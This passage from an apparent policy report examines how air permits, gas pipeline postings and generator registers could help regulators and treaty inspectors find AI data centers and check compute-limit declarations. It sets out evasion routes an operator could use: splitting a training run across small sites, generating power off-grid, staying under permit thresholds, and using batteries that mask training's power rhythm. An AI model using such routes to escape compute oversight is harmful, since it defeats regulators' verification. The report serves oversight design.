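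Disclosure lets people outside the agency check its work, and the Air Quality Board's own doubts about Ridgeline's limits show why such checks are useful. Under a reasonable rule, the agency would publish each unit's heat input, emission rate and hours from the start, but the developer could withhold the manufacturer's name until the equipment arrives. After that, people can often identify the model from aerial photographs, as those of Southaven showed.

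## Use of the records in overseeing AI training

Several proposals for controlling advanced AI would limit how much computing a developer may use to train a model. To enforce such a limit, a regulator or a treaty's inspectors would have to find every facility large enough to break it and learn what each one runs. Energy records are much better for finding facilities than for learning what they run.

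| What an overseer wants to know | Best energy record | How well it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large facility exists | Air permit, or a new gas delivery point | Well for most large US sites; poorly where a state treats turbines as mobile |
| Who runs it | Permit, gas contract, lessor's securities filings | Usually gives the owner, often under a subsidiary's name; rarely gives the tenant |
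| When it will start | Permit application for early warning; first gas delivery or turbine test for the actual start | Roughly from the application; often to within weeks from operating records |
| How much computing it holds | Turbine list combined with gas deliveries | To within a factor of about two; better if the chip model is known |
| Whether it is training a model | None | A steady load fits training, but it fits other work too |

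### How small a facility the records can catch

The value of these records depends heavily on where the limit on training runs is set. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and make owners declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two other proposals that set the ban a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷.

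The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that chips run at their full rated speed, and Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 16 kW | 2 years | 2,000 years |

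Virginia requires an air permit once a site has about 8 MW of ordinary backup diesel generators. That much backup power would support 3 to 6 MW of computers, or roughly 3,000 to 6,000 H100s, by the method used for VA2. A cluster just small enough to avoid a permit could therefore perform more than 10²⁴ calculations within about four days, so air permits would be nearly useless for enforcing the lower limit.

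The records would work much better for the higher threshold, 10²⁷ operations. Reaching it within a year would take about 32,000 H100s and 32 MW, and a US site of that size would normally need an air permit just for its backup generators. Real training runs don't reach the chips' full rated speed, so the developer would need an even larger site.

### Training, serving users and runs spread over several sites

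A pipeline's daily posting gives one number for the whole day. A training run and a busy chatbot service could both draw a steady 500 MW, and the postings would look the same. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modeling as other work that power monitoring alone can't distinguish from AI training. Few of those jobs need hundreds of megawatts, so the main difficulty at the largest sites is distinguishing training from serving users.

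Training and serving users do show different patterns of power use from second to second. In training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Users' requests arrive at random and produce no such rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated both and found that a meter taking at least two readings a second could detect at least 96 percent of training runs whose operator didn't try to hide them. Their detector responds to the rhythm, so any other load with a similar cycle would also set it off.

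No energy record comes close to that speed. Even VA2's 15-minute turbine readings are 1,800 times too slow for this purpose. A fast meter on the turbines might also miss the rhythm, because many sites have batteries that smooth out these swings, so the meter would have to measure the power between the batteries and the computers.

A site's power equipment is weak evidence of whether the site is used for training or for serving users. Thomas points out that a training run can save its progress and resume after an outage, while an outage at a site serving users cuts off customers. Developers can therefore accept less reliable power for training, so a large site with little backup is somewhat more likely to be a training site. But an operator can switch the chips to other work without changing the power equipment.

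A developer can also spread one training run over several sites, as Google did for the largest of its first Gemini models. The 32,000 chips in the example above could sit in four buildings that draw about 8 MW each and look like ordinary commercial data centers. An overseer who assessed each building separately might conclude that none could break the limit. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, separate groups of chips count as one cluster if the connection between them carries more than 25 gigabits a second. An overseer would need network records to check the connection's speed, because permits and gas contracts don't cover data links between sites.

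### How trackers use the records now

Epoch AI learns of data centers through news, company announcements and social media, then looks for them in satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: outdoor cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Permits can also show the owner, the number of planned buildings and the capacity of each generator. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is increasingly well below peak demand at the largest AI sites, so a calculation like the one for VA2 could underestimate their size.

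When Epoch AI doesn't know how many chips a site has, it estimates their power from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A statistical model predicts each cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI tries to catch such errors by comparing sources. For Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

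The bigger problem for an overseer is missing sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Sites under 100 MW are easy to miss and could add up to a lot of computing. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI often can't find out who rents the sites it has found.

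Global Energy Monitor tracks power plants using government data, permits, company reports and news, and compares its results with commercial databases. Its *Global Oil and Gas Plant Tracker* has a cutoff of 50 MW, or 20 MW in the European Union and the United Kingdom. The tracker adds up identical engines at a site, so a developer can't stay under the cutoff by using hundreds of small ones. This matters because engine capacity planned for data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW (Martos, 2026, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*).

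The tracker's main weakness for this purpose is that it is slow to reflect changes. Global Energy Monitor updates it each January and July, and xAI's 930 MW expansion at Southaven in spring 2026 fell entirely between two updates. Abandoned projects can also stay on the list for a long time. Unless an owner announces a suspension, Global Energy Monitor waits for two years without progress before marking a project as shelved.

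Cleanview's list covers only data centers that plan to generate their own power. Thomas's team read hundreds of permits, securities filings and utility filings to trace the equipment for 59 projects, and used satellite images to check whether construction had begun. Some entries still depend on inference. A 2025 utility document showed that Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW from the grid and that 150 MW more had been requested. Cleanview counted all 300 MW after satellite images suggested that a second substation was finished. Cleanview's forecasts also go out of date quickly. In mid-2026 Thomas expected about 3 GW of on-site generation to be operating by the end of the year, but by October his count implied about 4 GW.

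Trackers disagree even about how much generation is already running. In March 2026, BloombergNEF counted 2 GW of on-site gas generation at data centers worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). S&P Global reported that 451 Research, its technology research arm, had found about 1 GW at six sites. Permits and the Southaven order indicate a combined total of about 1.3 GW at Colossus 1, Southaven, Abilene and VA2 early that month. The twofold gap between the two trackers' counts would be a serious discrepancy in a treaty inspection, though it is tolerable in a market forecast.

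Inspectors would also need a method that the country under inspection could check. SemiAnalysis sells its data center model to companies and doesn't publish it. Epoch AI publishes its method but, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the satellite images.

### Energy records in verification proposals

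Energy data is a secondary tool in published plans for verifying AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight of these plans and found that five include monitoring power consumption to find undeclared facilities. Their list of detection methods has no separate entry for air permits or fuel contracts, and they mention permits only as one kind of document that investigators could gather.

Scher and colleagues' draft relies first on owners to report their clusters to their own government. Monitoring would begin on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Officials would use chip sales records, inspections and power data to look for unreported sites. Scher and colleagues argue that governments could share electricity data fairly easily because it is less sensitive than other intelligence. In one possible path to a treaty, the United States and China would begin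 with a joint declaration and limited disclosures, then exchange confidential yearly reports that include data centers' locations and capacities.

Energy records would be a good way to test operators' declarations of how many chips they have. If an operator declared 50,000 H100s at a site that received enough gas to generate 700 MW, inspectors would know that the declaration left something out. They could justify a visit without knowing what the computers were doing.

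*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and private documents to find hidden data centers. For example, the turbine lessor Solaris announced its venture with an xAI affiliate before the first turbine reached Southaven. The paper also proposes checking a building's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. The site plan in a permit application could give inspectors a starting point for this check.

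Koopmanschap and Barten object that power monitoring needs utilities' cooperation, and that an operator at any scale could escape it fairly easily by generating off-grid. They are right about utility data, but other evidence can still reveal off-grid generation. Southaven's turbines showed up in gas postings, neighbors' complaints and satellite readings. Hiding several hundred megawatts of gas generation would be hard unless a government was willing to keep the permits and pipeline records secret.

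Scher and colleagues expect large data centers to have big transmission lines that satellites can see, but a site with its own power plant may not need them. Inspectors would have to look for turbines, fuel supply and cooling equipment instead. Even then, satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from any other kind, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) acknowledges.

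The list of suspected sites would also be long. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Aluminum smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw similar steady loads, and EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

### Relying on agencies with no AI mandate

These records are useful mainly because they cost an overseer almost nothing. Agencies and pipeline operators already collect them, many are public, and companies can face penalties for false statements. An overseer can use them without waiting for a new AI law. Because companies prepare the records for air regulators and gas suppliers, they may want to understate emissions, but they have little reason to disguise how much power their computers need.

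The agencies that collect the records, however, have no responsibility for AI. A permit engineer reviewing a turbine's NOx emissions has no reason to ask what the chips are doing. An agency or court can also eliminate a useful record without considering AI oversight. EPA has proposed ending most greenhouse gas reporting and is working on a rule that could let some turbines count as mobile. Years before anyone wanted to track AI data centers, an appeals court struck down FERC's posting rule for pipelines within Texas in a case about the limits of FERC's authority.

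An overseer should use the records now, because they provide leads and ways to check what companies declare. But AI rules should not depend on air and gas laws staying as they are. Changes in those laws would affect an AI regulator much less if it had its own power to demand fuel and generation data.

### Records in other countries

Ireland and the United Kingdom license large generator fleets much as US states do. Both require a full industrial permit once a site's equipment can burn fuel at a rate of 50 MW or more. Diesel generators turn roughly 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, so a data center reaches the threshold with about 20 MW of backup capacity. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency publishes applications and licences online, and England's Environment Agency keeps a public register. These files have the same limitation as Virginia's, since they describe engines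 that rarely run.

Data centers in the European Union also have to report their energy use under the Energy Efficiency Directive. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026) criticizes the scheme's metrics, which don't measure efficiency directly and can encourage operators to build larger sites that use more power. Limited access would matter more to an overseer, because the reports cover individual facilities but the public sees only combined figures.

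China publishes some useful documents. In 2025 Bloomberg reporters used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to find plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at data centers in China's western deserts. Outsiders can also study sites from above. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 report on Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. But China has nothing comparable to the daily gas postings of US pipelines. In the Gulf states, outsiders depend mostly on company announcements and satellite images.

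An international agreement that relied on public records would reveal much more about American facilities than about Chinese or Gulf ones. It would also depend on each government continuing to publish, and a government that planned to cheat could stop. Negotiators would do better to require every country to declare each site's location, generating capacity, grid connection and fuel use. The agreement should also provide for checking these declarations with satellite images and a right to inspect. US public records would still help, because other countries could use them to check American declarations without asking the US government.

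### Proposals for better records

The most advanced proposal in late 2026 was a mandatory federal survey of data centers. EIA (2026) began with voluntary pilots in March, asking 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia area about at least one data center each. That month Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked EIA for a mandatory survey, and in April Warren's office (2026) published EIA's reply that it planned to develop one. EIA proposed an annual survey on November 27. It would cover data centers of 1 MW or more and have about 1,400 filers, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Comments are open until January 26, 2027.

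The survey could close the largest gap in EIA's generator inventory, which covers only plants connected to the grid. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒, describes a definition based on a facility's equipment and design capacity, under which a campus with shared power and cooling also has to report. If the final form keeps that definition and doesn't add a grid condition, Colossus 2 would have to file even with no utility connection. A yearly report still wouldn't show when a training run began, and outsiders would learn little about any particular site if EIA published only totals.

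EIA will also have to make companies answer. When a Texas agency surveyed data centers about their water use, less than a third of the companies responded (Martinez 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*).

Other new federal measures depend on a grid connection. 商傳媒 reports that FERC approved a requirement that utilities list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, including in the PJM region. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, has proposed standards for computing loads of the same size connected at high voltage. Neither measure would do much to reveal an off-grid data center, which has no utility to report it.

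A national register of on-site generation would fill that gap, but no federal agency ran one in late 2026. EIA could create most of it by dropping the grid-connection requirement from Form EIA-860 and explicitly including mobile units. The appendix to Mississippi's July order would be a good model for the register's contents, with serial numbers and monthly fuel and generation figures added. Owners would need to report new units within days, because xAI added 31 turbines at Southaven in less than seven weeks.

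Such a register still couldn't show whether a data center was training AI. To detect training, an agreement could require fast power meters outside the operator's control, which Kimpson and colleagues suggest clamping onto the cables that supply the data center. Inspectors would need access to the site to install the meters and protect them from tampering. The method needs a trial at a real data center, because Kimpson and colleagues tested it only on simulated power data.
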